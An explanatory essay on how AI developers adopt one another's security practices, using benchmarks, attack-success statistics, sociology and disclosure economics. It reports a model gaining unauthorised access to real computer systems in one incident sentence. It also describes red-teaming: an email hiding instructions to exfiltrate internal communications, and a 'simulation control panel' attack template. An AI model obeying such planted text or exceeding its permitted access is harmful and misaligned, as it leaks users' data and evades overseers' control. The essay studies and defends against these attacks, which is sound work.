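# How security practices spread among AI developers through public claims and shared benchmarks

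## What are security practices, public claims and shared benchmarks in AI development?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large language models and sell access to them. Customers use the models as chatbots or as agents, which read emails and web pages, write code and operate other software on a user's behalf. Attackers can try to manipulate or steal these models. Security practices are the things developers do regularly to find or reduce weaknesses, such as attacking their own models before release, screening what the models read, paying outsiders for reports of flaws and limiting which staff can copy a trained model. Developers also make public claims about how well these practices work. Some of these claims rest on shared benchmarks, which are standard tests run on models from several developers.

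Competing AI companies read each other's claims, and a practice that starts at one company often appears later at another. The practice has spread by diffusion if the second company adopted it because the first already used it or claimed to. It is often hard to tell whether this happened in a given case, partly because "security" covers two rather different things.

### Robustness and the protection of model weights

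Robustness is how well a model or product keeps behaving as intended when someone tries to make it misbehave. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get help that the developer has trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in the model's input, and the injection is indirect when those instructions are in content that the model reads during a task. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 gives an example of indirect injection in which an agent has to summarise an email, and hidden text in the email tells it to send out all recent internal communications. The attacker does not have to choose a victim, because one poisoned web page can compromise any agent that opens it.

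The other kind of security protects the company's own systems, above all the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who copies the weights can run the model outside the developer's control. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular of a report its chief executive wrote with the research organisation RAND, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and defines five levels of protection. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on the research group FAR.AI's site, explained that level 1 protects against amateurs, level 3 against crime syndicates and insiders, and level 5 against a state that has made the company a priority target. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scheme to research know-how, which is harder to protect because an employee can reveal some of it in a short conversation.

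Outsiders can freely test only the first of these, because anyone with access to a public model can attack it and count the results. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discussed one such trial, in which 6,000 attempts failed against an email assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, and warned that this does not guarantee the next attempt will fail. Outside testers also see only the combined effect of a model and any safeguards the developer has added, such as classifiers that screen inputs and actions. When Anthropic compared Opus 5 with rival models, it had to use the rivals' public endpoints and could not tell whether extra safeguards were running there.

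Nobody can lawfully try to break into a developer's data centre without permission, so no comparable public trial exists for model weights. The speaker in *Security* noted that the facts about current protection are not publicly stated anywhere, then offered a personal estimate. RAND is hardly more definite about even the basic measures at its lower levels, which it says most frontier developers "might already be implementing".

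### The forms a public claim takes

The shortest form of public claim is the launch statement. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* described the new model as harder to trick with prompt injection "than any other frontier model in the industry". Such a statement ranks the model without giving the test conditions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 gives the test conditions, with separate figures for coding, computer use and browsing, and for different numbers of attempts. It also states that the company does not claim to have solved the problem. According to VentureBeat, the card for the next model, Opus 4.6, reported no successes in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against the same model and, without safeguards, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. The breakdown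 matters because a launch statement could have quoted either the coding result or the graphical interface result.

A framework commitment is a promise about the future that a developer makes in its safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what protections they trigger. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company treats Opus 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, so it applies protections that include real-time classifiers, a bug bounty programme and controls against the theft of model weights. One commitment can thus cover security against both misuse and theft, although outsiders can check only part of it.

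A bug bounty is a security practice in which a developer pays outsiders who find a way past its defenses. The developer makes a public claim when it publishes what those outsiders found. Anthropic included results from a live bounty in earlier system cards. When it released Opus 5, it said the bounty for that model was still being set up.

Unlike all of these, an incident report is usually bad news for the company that publishes it. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it later said it was planning an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Such a report can reveal something about a company's internal controls that no benchmark would pick up, though the company still decides how much detail to give.

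### What makes a benchmark shared

A benchmark is a set of test cases with a fixed way of scoring them. Many published figures come from private tests. Anthropic, for instance, reported how often an internal attacking program succeeded against its browser extension when given 100 attempts in each test environment. A rival could build a similar test but could not run the same one.

The Agent Red Teaming benchmark, or ART, is shared in a much fuller sense. As described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), researchers from the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built it from a public contest held in March and April 2025. The contest was sponsored by the institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Across 44 simulated scenarios, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their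 rules, for example by leaking a patient's medical records. The agents ran on 22 models from eight developers. From the more than 62,000 attempts that succeeded, the researchers selected 4,700 attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest.

The developers shared the funding, scenarios, attacks and scoring rules, and an outside company held the test. Not every shared benchmark has all of these features. The most important feature is that the same cases and scoring apply to models from different developers.

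A model's presence in a shared benchmark is weak evidence of its developer's own practices. Gray Swan ran the ART tests whose results Anthropic published for Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's launch chart included scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Those scores do not show that OpenAI or Google had begun using ART in their own release decisions.

### Attack success rates

These tests usually measure the attack success rate. This can be the share of single attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal, or the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second figure is often closer to the real danger, because an attacker who can keep sending emails to an agent gets many attempts.

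If every attempt had the same chance p of succeeding, and no attempt affected any other, a single attempt would fail with probability 1 − p. All k attempts would fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The chart that Anthropic published at the launch of Opus 4.5 provides data for testing the formula. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribed it as showing that "prompt-injection style attacks" succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Putting p = 0.047 into the formula gives about 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% for a hundred, which is far too high.

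The formula is wrong because scenarios differ in difficulty. If each attempt had a 9.4% chance of success in half of them and no chance in the other half, the average success rate for one attempt would still be 4.7%. With repeated attempts, the attacker would soon succeed in nearly all of the easier half, but the overall rate would never exceed 50%.

| Attempts per scenario | Reported for Opus 4.5 | Formula, all scenarios equally hard | Invented case, half easy and half impossible |
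|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 31% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 50% |

The reported figures lie between the two simple models at a hundred attempts, as expected if the real scenarios ranged from easy to very hard. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in repeated attempts to jailbreak several models with 159 harmful requests. The results for each request followed the formula, but the average success rate over all requests rose much more slowly because a few requests had a tiny chance of success per attempt. The negative logarithm of that average fell roughly as a·k^(−b), where a and b are constants for the model and the type of attack. The exception was a small model, Llama 3 8B, whose average rose quickly because every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts.

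Attempts may also not be independent. An attacker who learns from each failure succeeds more often than the formula predicts, while one who sends near-copies of the same bad attack succeeds less often.

A test of Opus 5 shows how much difficulty can vary between scenarios. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800. All the successes came in one scenario. If the scenarios had been equally hard, about two-thirds of them should have had at least one success at that rate.

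So nobody can convert a one-attempt figure into a hundred-attempt figure, or the reverse, without knowing how the difficulty is spread. Two models with the same score on one can differ on the other. In the launch chart, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were nearly equal at one attempt, at 12.5% and 12.6%, but at a hundred attempts the figures were 92.0% and 87.8%.

The choice of what to count can change the reported figure just as much. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan contest and gives three figures for Opus 4.5, all of them correct. Of all attempts against the model, including clumsy ones, 0.5% succeeded. When the researchers reran a selection of attacks that had already beaten at least one model, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5. Contestants had broken the model at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%.

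### How to recognise diffusion

To show that one developer adopted a practice from another, the evidence must at least show that the other developer used or announced it first, because a developer can only follow a practice it had some way of knowing about. Publication dates are a rough guide to this order, since a company may run a test privately for a year before publishing a result.

Explicit credit is much better evidence of borrowing. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic named Gray Swan as the developer of ART, cited the paper and reported results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, the same counts the paper had used four months earlier. This documents borrowing from an outside tester and a government institute, but not from a competitor.

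When a company doesn't credit a source, wording or test material that matches another company's can be evidence of borrowing. The more arbitrary the shared detail, the stronger the evidence. Two companies might both decide to test for prompt injection, but they are unlikely to write the same 44 scenarios independently. Even then, the source may be uncertain. A rival that reported ART scores at 1, 10 and 100 attempts in 2026 could have followed Anthropic or worked directly from the paper.

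The hardest step is to exclude common causes. Developers face many of the same attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found one attack template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, that worked with small changes in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. If several companies introduced a defence against it in the same month, they might all have been responding to the attackers. Developers also sell to the same customers, who may ask every supplier the same security questions, and they are subject to the same laws. Anthropic, for example, keeps a compliance framework that covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, and a competitor with a similar document may have the same legal duties. It helps to check whether developers not subject to the same laws or customer demands did the same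 thing, and whether the later adopter copied some detail that neither the law nor the threat required.

A company can adopt a security document without adopting a security practice, and it can adopt a practice without ending up with an effective defence. It adopts a document when it adds a prompt injection section to its system card or publishes a safety framework with familiar headings. It adopts a practice when it attacks every new model before release and acts on the results. A defence is effective if attacks fail more often than they did before.

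Anthropic's own figures show that adopting a security practice does not guarantee an effective defence. When Anthropic tested an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in computer-use scenarios without extended reasoning, added safeguards cut the success rate of a single attack attempt from 28.4% to 18.9%. Over 200 attempts they made no useful difference, with a success rate of 85.7% without them and 92.9% with them. Later safeguards did far better in a browser test with ten attempts per scenario, where attackers broke through in 71 of 129 scenarios against the unprotected Claude Mythos 5 and in none with its strongest safeguards on. A rival that copied either set would have adopted "safeguards against prompt injection", but the results would be very different. For the protection of model weights, the public evidence is mostly limited to developers' documents, because outsiders cannot run the attack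 that would show whether a developer follows the practices it describes and whether they work.

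## Why would one developer adopt a rival's security practice?

Copying a rival's security practice can take a lot of work. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who works at Anthropic, described what the company had to do to make its models resist jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological weapons. Engineers had to build classifiers into the production systems and keep those systems running smoothly and cheaply. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide who could have an exemption, and make sure partners who served the models on other platforms ran the same classifiers. Many of the people who had to help had other priorities.

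A developer might adopt a rival's security practice because customers want it, but sociologists have proposed other reasons. In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) asked why organisations in the same field grow alike, a tendency they called isomorphism. They argued that its main cause had shifted from market competition to the state and the professions, and they described three processes: coercive (pressure from those with power over an organisation), mimetic (imitation under uncertainty) and normative (the shared standards of a profession). Any of these can spread a practice whether or not it works.

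### Four reasons to copy a practice

The simplest reason is competition for customers. A bank that wants an agent to read its staff's email can ask each supplier how often attackers trick its product, and a supplier that loses the contract has a reason to improve. If practices spread this way, companies that sell to the same customers are likely to adopt them first, and to adopt mainly the parts that customers can check. A developer whose customers never ask about security is likely to adopt even a good practice slowly.

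A company may also copy a rival because it doesn't know what else to do. This kind of copying, called mimetic isomorphism, is strongest where people understand a technology poorly and have vague goals, as in AI security. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it often could not tell whether its models had passed the danger thresholds in its own policy, because the science of evaluation was too immature. A company in that position can at least do what a respected competitor does, which is easy to defend if something goes wrong. This imitation is likely to be most common where nobody can measure results, and followers are likely to copy incidental details along with the useful parts.

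Developers may also copy a respected company when it loosens its commitments. After Anthropic revised its policy in 2026 and dropped its promise to stop training if it lacked adequate safeguards, the research organisation GovAI expected other companies to react. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI hoped they would adopt Anthropic's new public risk reports, but worried they would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

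In normative isomorphism, people carry practices between companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worked at Google Brain and then OpenAI before co-founding the company, and employees who move like this take their idea of good practice with them. Outside organisations can also spread practices. Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea of a responsible scaling policy, and only later joined Anthropic. Two companies that heard the same pitch could publish similar policies without either copying the other. A shared contractor such as Gray Swan can also carry a testing method between its clients. If this is the main route, practices should spread through shared people and contractors, and companies without those connections should adopt them later.

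Coercive isomorphism depends on the power of governments, large customers and investors to make demands of an AI developer. Companies that face the same demand should respond at about the same time and in similar words. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. Meta published its framework about a week before that deadline, and the forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* predicted that several more companies would publish theirs within days. The timing suggests that the deadline mattered more to Meta than anything a rival had recently done.

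Companies that act under pressure also have a reason to do the minimum. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, in February 2025 Elon Musk's xAI published a draft framework that consisted largely of placeholders. It published a fuller version in August, six months late. The Seoul promise was voluntary, so xAI had little to lose by missing the deadline.

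### Adopting a structure without the practice

The placeholder draft is an extreme case of a pattern sociologists had described long before. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many organisations survive because outsiders regard them as properly run, and that this can matter more than how well they do their work. A hospital, for example, gains legitimacy and money by having the departments, qualified staff and procedures that people expect, even if some of these do little for patients.

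General rules often fit particular tasks badly, and close inspection would document the mismatch. Managers therefore let daily work differ from the official structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They leave the work to professionals, describe goals vaguely and avoid collecting data on results. Organisations in the same industry can then have similar official structures but do very different things in practice.

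Decoupling need not involve fraud. Meyer and Rowan thought that employees in decoupled organisations often act in good faith and work hard to make things turn out well, sometimes by ignoring the official procedure. They also did not expect every organisation to decouple. A car company has to produce cars that work because customers can inspect them, but outsiders find it much harder to judge what a school has produced.

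Outsiders can test resistance to prompt injection, much as they can test a car, but the protection of model weights is harder for them to judge, like the quality of a school. Meyer and Rowan's theory therefore predicts more decoupling between policy and practice in weight security. It also predicts that companies with decoupled policies will avoid inspection, so a developer's willingness to let independent reviewers see its internal evidence is a reason to take its policy more seriously.

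Even large developers can have small gaps between policy and practice. Model Republic described how Google updated its Deep Think model and said that evaluations of an earlier model still applied. When asked further, Google added that it had run more safety evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, users had a new model for seven days without a model card, even though Google's practice was to publish them.

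Anthropic's account of its own policy is evidence that a published document can change what a company does, at least when managers treat it as a target and assign someone to check progress. The company credits the policy with making it build better classifiers, and Karnofsky believes it would not have reached its current resistance to weapons-related jailbreaks without something very similar. They say a public goal was embarrassing to miss and gave staff in many departments a reason to cooperate.

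### The race to the top

Anthropic has long hoped that its policies would influence other companies. In October 2023, co-founder Jared Kaplan said he hoped competitors would adopt similar ones, according to City AM's *Anthropic founder calls for a 'race to the top' in AI safety*. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy describes it as a possible prototype for other companies. In TIME's *Inside Anthropic* (2024), Amodei argued that the way Anthropic competes in the market can start a "race to the top" on safety.

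The argument works only if five things are true. A leading company must be able to afford the practice, and its rivals must be able to see it. Customers, employees or governments must reward it. Companies that are behind must then adopt it, and what they adopt must be effective.

Anthropic can clearly afford some costly practices. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the company had delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that the delay had real commercial consequences. Anthropic still became a leading developer. More recently, the critic Nathan Calvin pointed to $500 billion in computing deals and the end of Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei defended the company by listing costly choices it had made, including aggressive filtering of biology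 requests, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), accepted that these choices had cost the company a lot, but thought that other considerations had forced several of them.

The limit seems to come where adopting a practice would make the company lose its lead. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability that within two years its models would reach capabilities at which the old policy implied protecting them against theft by state-backed attackers. Karnofsky thought the only plausible ways to provide that protection so soon were to pause development, perhaps for years, or to restrict the models so much that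 the effect would be similar. A company that did either might no longer be the one its rivals watch. So the first premise holds for practices that a leader can adopt without losing its lead, which excludes some of the most important ones.

A rival can read Anthropic's framework and test whether a public Claude model refuses dangerous requests, but it cannot see how Anthropic guards its weights, and the written policy may not make this clear. According to Karnofsky, even people who followed the work disagreed about whether the security standard in ASL-3, the stricter set of safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025, was meant to stop technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. A competitor copying ASL-3 security would have had to guess whether to protect against such employees.

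There is little evidence that anyone rewards these practices. Developers respond when customers complain that a model is unreliable, but most customers gain nothing directly from a classifier that stops strangers from making biological weapons, and some lose when it blocks legitimate work. In 2026, when Anthropic reviewed what its policy had achieved, it listed better safeguards, similar policies at other companies and an influence on legislation, but did not mention customers.

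Employees may care more. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI partly because they thought its leaders were not taking the technology's risks seriously enough, so a company's reputation for safety can affect where researchers work. Governments have both encouraged and discouraged caution. Anthropic points to laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks, but it also says that policymakers now put competitiveness first. Futurism reported that Trump administration officials had threatened to end Anthropic's business with the Pentagon, including a $200 million contract, because the company would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. That dispute was about permitted uses, not security, but it shows that a company can risk losing a customer by restricting how its models are used.

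Anthropic wrote in 2026 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its first policy within a few months, and that some companies later introduced classifiers like its own to guard against biological weapons. Meta took 17 months to adopt a framework, so Amodei exaggerated when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that "the other companies all followed suit" within a few months. He also said that Anthropic sometimes follows the others.

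It is also unclear how much of this Anthropic caused. Dubach (2026) pointed out in *Two Anthropics* that shared regulatory pressure could have produced similar frameworks. METR's work on the same idea is another possible common source. Anthropic's influence is still plausible for the earliest followers, which acted before the Seoul deadline existed.

The lagging companies have since moved in different directions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, kept Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the top three. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A company can fall in a ranking without getting worse, but the institute also described xAI as deteriorating. A race to the top should at least lead the slower companies to improve, but here it did so for Meta at most.

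The last premise, that the adopted practice works, is doubtful even for the leader. Anthropic's policy led it to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how quickly data can leave its systems, which make it harder to copy a large file of model weights unnoticed. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet but worries that the focus on weights may have led the company to neglect many smaller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. A follower that copied only the well-known measures could have the same gaps.

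### Adler's objection and the best reply

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepts that competition can make developers safer but argues that this isn't enough. Every relevant developer has to adopt practices that are safe enough, and competition doesn't ensure that the slowest will. Adler calls this the adoption problem, and the main example is Meta's 17-month delay. Adler proposes combining the race to the top with rules that set a minimum for everyone.

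Adler's objection is much stronger for misuse, and for the theft of weights that could be misused, than for attacks on a developer's own customers. If one developer's agent resists prompt injection, that developer's customers are safer even if every rival ignores the problem. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon can try each capable model and use the one with the weakest safeguards. Better safeguards at four companies do little to stop that person if a fifth offers an equally capable model without them.

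The best reply is that voluntary practices help to produce the rules Adler wants. Karnofsky describes this as one of the original goals of scaling policies, since lawmakers can more easily require a safeguard when several large developers already use it and have shown that it is feasible. The Seoul promise partly supports this reply, because companies there agreed to publish the kind of document that Anthropic and others already had. Meta may have responded to the Seoul deadline and not directly to Anthropic, but the early frameworks probably helped to shape what companies promised to publish by then. Adler also notes that Anthropic does not appear to have claimed that a race to the top would be sufficient.

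The remaining disagreement is about whether regulation will follow and how much it will require. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that the case for these policies had always depended heavily on their becoming regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely. Anthropic is more positive and cites laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice. However, as Anthropic describes them, these rules require developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Such a rule can make a lagging developer publish a framework but leaves most of Adler's adoption problem unsolved.

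### Which practices should spread easily?

A practice should spread more easily if it is cheap, visible to outsiders and helpful to paying customers than if it is expensive, hidden and mainly protects people who buy nothing from the developer. A simple example with invented figures shows how large the difference can be. A leader has already adopted two practices, and a follower is deciding whether to copy them.

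| Millions of dollars, invented | Defence against prompt injection | Stricter protection of model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's cost of copying | 2 | 20 |
| Sales it keeps by matching the leader | 5 | 1 |
| Losses of its own that it avoids | 0 | 4 |
| Follower's net gain | +3 | −15 |
| Harm to outsiders avoided | 1 | 50 |

The follower copies a practice if the sales it keeps and the losses it avoids add up to more than the cost. Copying the prompt injection defence keeps 5 in sales, avoids no losses and costs 2, so the follower gains 3 and copies it. Copying the protection of weights keeps 1 in sales, avoids 4 in losses and costs 20, so the follower would lose 15 and doesn't copy it. Copying would also spare outsiders losses of 50, but this doesn't affect the decision because the follower doesn't pay for them. A fine or subsidy of more than 15 would make copying worthwhile, and so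 would a way for customers to verify weight security, if enough of them cared.

If the defence had cost 2 from the start, both companies would have adopted it independently, and this would not count as diffusion. Suppose instead that developing it from scratch costs 8 and the first company to have it gains 5 in sales. Going first would lose a company 3, so none would do it for profit alone. If a leader does it anyway and publishes the method, the follower's cost drops to 2 and copying becomes worthwhile. Once the rival catches up, the leader loses the 5 in extra sales and has spent 8 on a defence that both companies now have. This is how the race to the top is meant to work, and it depends on a leader willing to lose money.

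Publishing a security method helps other developers less when the method protects model weights. Much of the burden comes from restricting access and slowing down researchers, and each company has to bear that itself. But a developer may have a strong reason of its own to protect its weights, since it loses a valuable asset if someone steals them. It will then spend up to the value of what it could lose, which may still be far less than the harm the theft would do to everyone else.

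Classifiers that block help with biological weapons are an intermediate case. They are expensive and mostly protect outsiders, but people can test whether a public model has them. The calculation in the table suggests that few developers would copy them, yet Anthropic reports that some companies have introduced them. Professional norms or expected regulation, which the example omits, may explain the difference.

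Formal models of AI competition can leave out customers' demand for safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Safety affects the race only by slowing a team down. No customer pays more for it, and a team cannot reduce how much it slows the others by publishing what it has learned. Under those assumptions, more teams or more hostility between them can increase the danger.

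These assumptions fit the protection of weights better than they fit defences against prompt injection, which can win sales. In the model, the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its safety to stay ahead. Developers usually announce a new model's capabilities and its resistance to attack together, so the same launch can give a rival reason both to copy a defence and to hurry.

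## Why do developers publish robustness results or withhold them?

A developer can copy a rival's defence only if it knows about it, and much of what it knows comes from what the rival publishes. Economists have argued that sellers should publish nearly everything about their products' quality, even when the news is bad. AI developers publish much more selectively, sometimes to protect the public and sometimes mainly to protect the company.

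### Why silence can look like bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of closed boxes that might hold any number of apples from zero to 100. The seller can say nothing, or something vague such as "at least three apples", but cannot lie because the buyer will count them later. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. A buyer who hears nothing should assume the box is empty. A seller who expects buyers to reason like this does best by stating the true number. The argument applies even to a monopolist.

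In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) got the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but cannot misreport them. If the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer assumes the worst about it, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. When there are several sellers, the one with the best product discloses first, then the next best, and so on until only the worst is silent, a process economists call unravelling.

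Suppose four AI developers have all run the same prompt injection test. Developer A's attack success rate is 2%, B's is 10%, C's is 20% and D's is 40%. Buyers know that these are the four results but not which developer got which. Before anyone publishes, buyers assume each developer's rate is the average, (2 + 10 + 20 + 40) / 4 = 18%. A and B are both better than that, so they publish. Buyers now know that each remaining developer's rate is either 20% or 40%, and they assume 30%. That makes C look worse than it is, so C publishes as well. Buyers can then work out D's rate whether or not D publishes it.

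Publishing also has drawbacks, such as the staff time it takes and awkward questions from customers. Suppose these drawbacks hurt a developer as much as a 12-point rise in the rate that buyers assume. The table covers the developers one at a time, from best to worst.

| Still silent | Rate buyers assume | Next to decide | Gain from publishing | If publishing is free | If it costs 12 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
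| A, B, C, D | 18% | A (2%) | 16 points | Publishes | Publishes |
| B, C, D | 23.3% | B (10%) | 13.3 points | Publishes | Publishes |
| C, D | 30% | C (20%) | 10 points | Publishes | Stays silent |
| D | 40% | D (40%) | 0 points | Makes no difference | Not reached |

C would gain 10 points by publishing, less than the 12-point cost, so it stays silent. D benefits because buyers now assume its rate is 30% when it is really 40%. The result also depends on how suspicious buyers are. If they had assumed 40% for every silent developer from the start, C would have gained 20 points by publishing and would have published despite the cost.

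Evidence from other markets suggests that sellers disclose more when disclosure takes less work. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a research review, cites a study in which eBay sellers posted more photos of their goods after switching to professional software for posting them. AI developers may likewise publish more robustness results when an outside tester does most of the work.

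### Where the argument fails in AI security

Unravelling requires claims that buyers can check. Grossman contrasted a diamond's weight, which is easy to check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is hard to check, partly because the meaning of "best" is unclear. Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.5 was harder to trick than any other frontier model resembles the doctor's claim. The launch chart, which showed results from Gray Swan's tests, was closer to the diamond's weight. But buyers cannot check private tests or measure security the way they can weigh a diamond.

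When claims are easy to make and nobody checks them, the worst sellers may be the keenest to make them. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, studied this using the seals that websites displayed to show they were trustworthy. A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites. Edelman compared about half a million popular sites using data from a company called SiteAdvisor. Its software signed up to sites, counted the junk mail that followed and installed the programs they offered to look for spyware. Among sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one, so an untrustworthy site was more than twice as likely as a trustworthy one to have the seal.

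TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants said about themselves, and the sites it certified paid its fees. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and did better. Only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, although the numbers are too small to rule out chance. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding and said that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both sides could be right, since TRUSTe's rules did not cover some of what SiteAdvisor measured, such as spyware. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

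There is no similar study of AI developers, but the same thing could happen to robustness claims. Claiming robustness in a launch post takes almost no effort, and developers with weak defences have the most to gain if buyers believe them. Hiring an outside company to run the attacks is more like BBBOnLine's approach, though the tester may still depend on the developer for future work.

Grossman also suggested that sellers guarantee the outcome when buyers cannot check quality. A car buyer can't easily inspect the construction but will notice a breakdown, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns instead of a statement about quality. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay for losses from prompt injection, but it would need some way to tell these from losses caused by a customer's own carelessness.

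The four imaginary developers also ran the same test. Real developers use different attacks and numbers of attempts, so a buyer cannot directly compare one company's 10% with another's 20%. Each company also has many results to choose from. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. This assumption is little help in judging an AI model. A buyer who saw only Opus 4.6's perfect result in a coding environment could infer that its other results were no better, but not how much worse it had done in a graphical interface.

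Buyers also compare products on more than security. Hotz and Xiao showed that when products differ in several ways and buyers want different things, even a high-quality seller may prefer not to disclose its quality when disclosure is free. Buyers who know more about quality may switch more readily, which can force every seller to cut prices. Dranove and Jin describe a related model of two competitors in which the one that moves first discloses less than it would if both decided at the same time. A leading AI developer that expects rivals to respond to its figures might hold back for the same reason.

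In Milgrom's main model, the buyer can tell when the salesman is hiding something, but outsiders usually don't know whether a silent AI developer has a bad result or never ran the test. Suppose two more developers join the example and neither has tested its model. Buyers' best guess for each of them is the original average of 18%. After A, B and C have published, the average for the three silent companies is (40 + 18 + 18) / 3, or about 25%. D can now hide among companies that have nothing to publish. This also gives a developer that fears a bad result a reason not to run the test.

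Real buyers are also often less suspicious than the buyers in these models. Before US law required nutrition labels, many producers of high-fat salad dressing left the fat content off the bottle. The fattiest dressings lost a lot of sales once the law required disclosure, so many shoppers had evidently not treated the missing label as a warning. Companies that buy AI agents may have security staff who ask harder questions than shoppers do. But even investors, who have money at stake, react more slowly to earnings announced late on a Friday.

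A missing prompt injection figure is only weak evidence that an AI developer's defences are bad. Dranove and Jin describe research on American health insurance plans, only about half of which voluntarily disclosed their quality through an independent body. Some plans submitted their data but told the body not to publish it under their names. The plans that allowed publication were better on average, but many of the others were just as good.

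Finally, competition for customers pushes developers to publish bad results only if buyers care about what was tested. Few customers have a reason to ask how well a model resists strangers who want help with biological weapons, so competition would do little to get bad results of that kind published, even with perfect tests and very suspicious buyers.

### Reasons to publish

The most obvious reason to publish a robustness result is that it's better than everyone else's. In the example, A has the most to gain from publishing and needs no outside pressure. Developers with this motive publish mainly on tests where they lead. This motive cannot explain why a company would publish unflattering rates, as Anthropic has sometimes done.

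Publishing can also help a company hire. In March 2025 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic after seven years at Google. Carlini (2025), in *Career Update*, wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder and that research on security flaws should be open by default. According to Carlini, Anthropic publishes safety research because it doesn't think safety should be a competitive advantage, but keeps its methods for training better models and building products secret. This was a new recruit's impression, however, and Carlini acknowledged receiving assurances that others might not get.

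In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reported that researchers at the data company Zeki thought tighter publication rules might have made DeepMind less attractive. According to Zeki's figures, in 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. A quarter of those who left in the previous year went to Anthropic. The staff Nolan interviewed also mentioned cash offers from rivals, shares in companies about to go public and low morale, so it is unclear how much the rules mattered.

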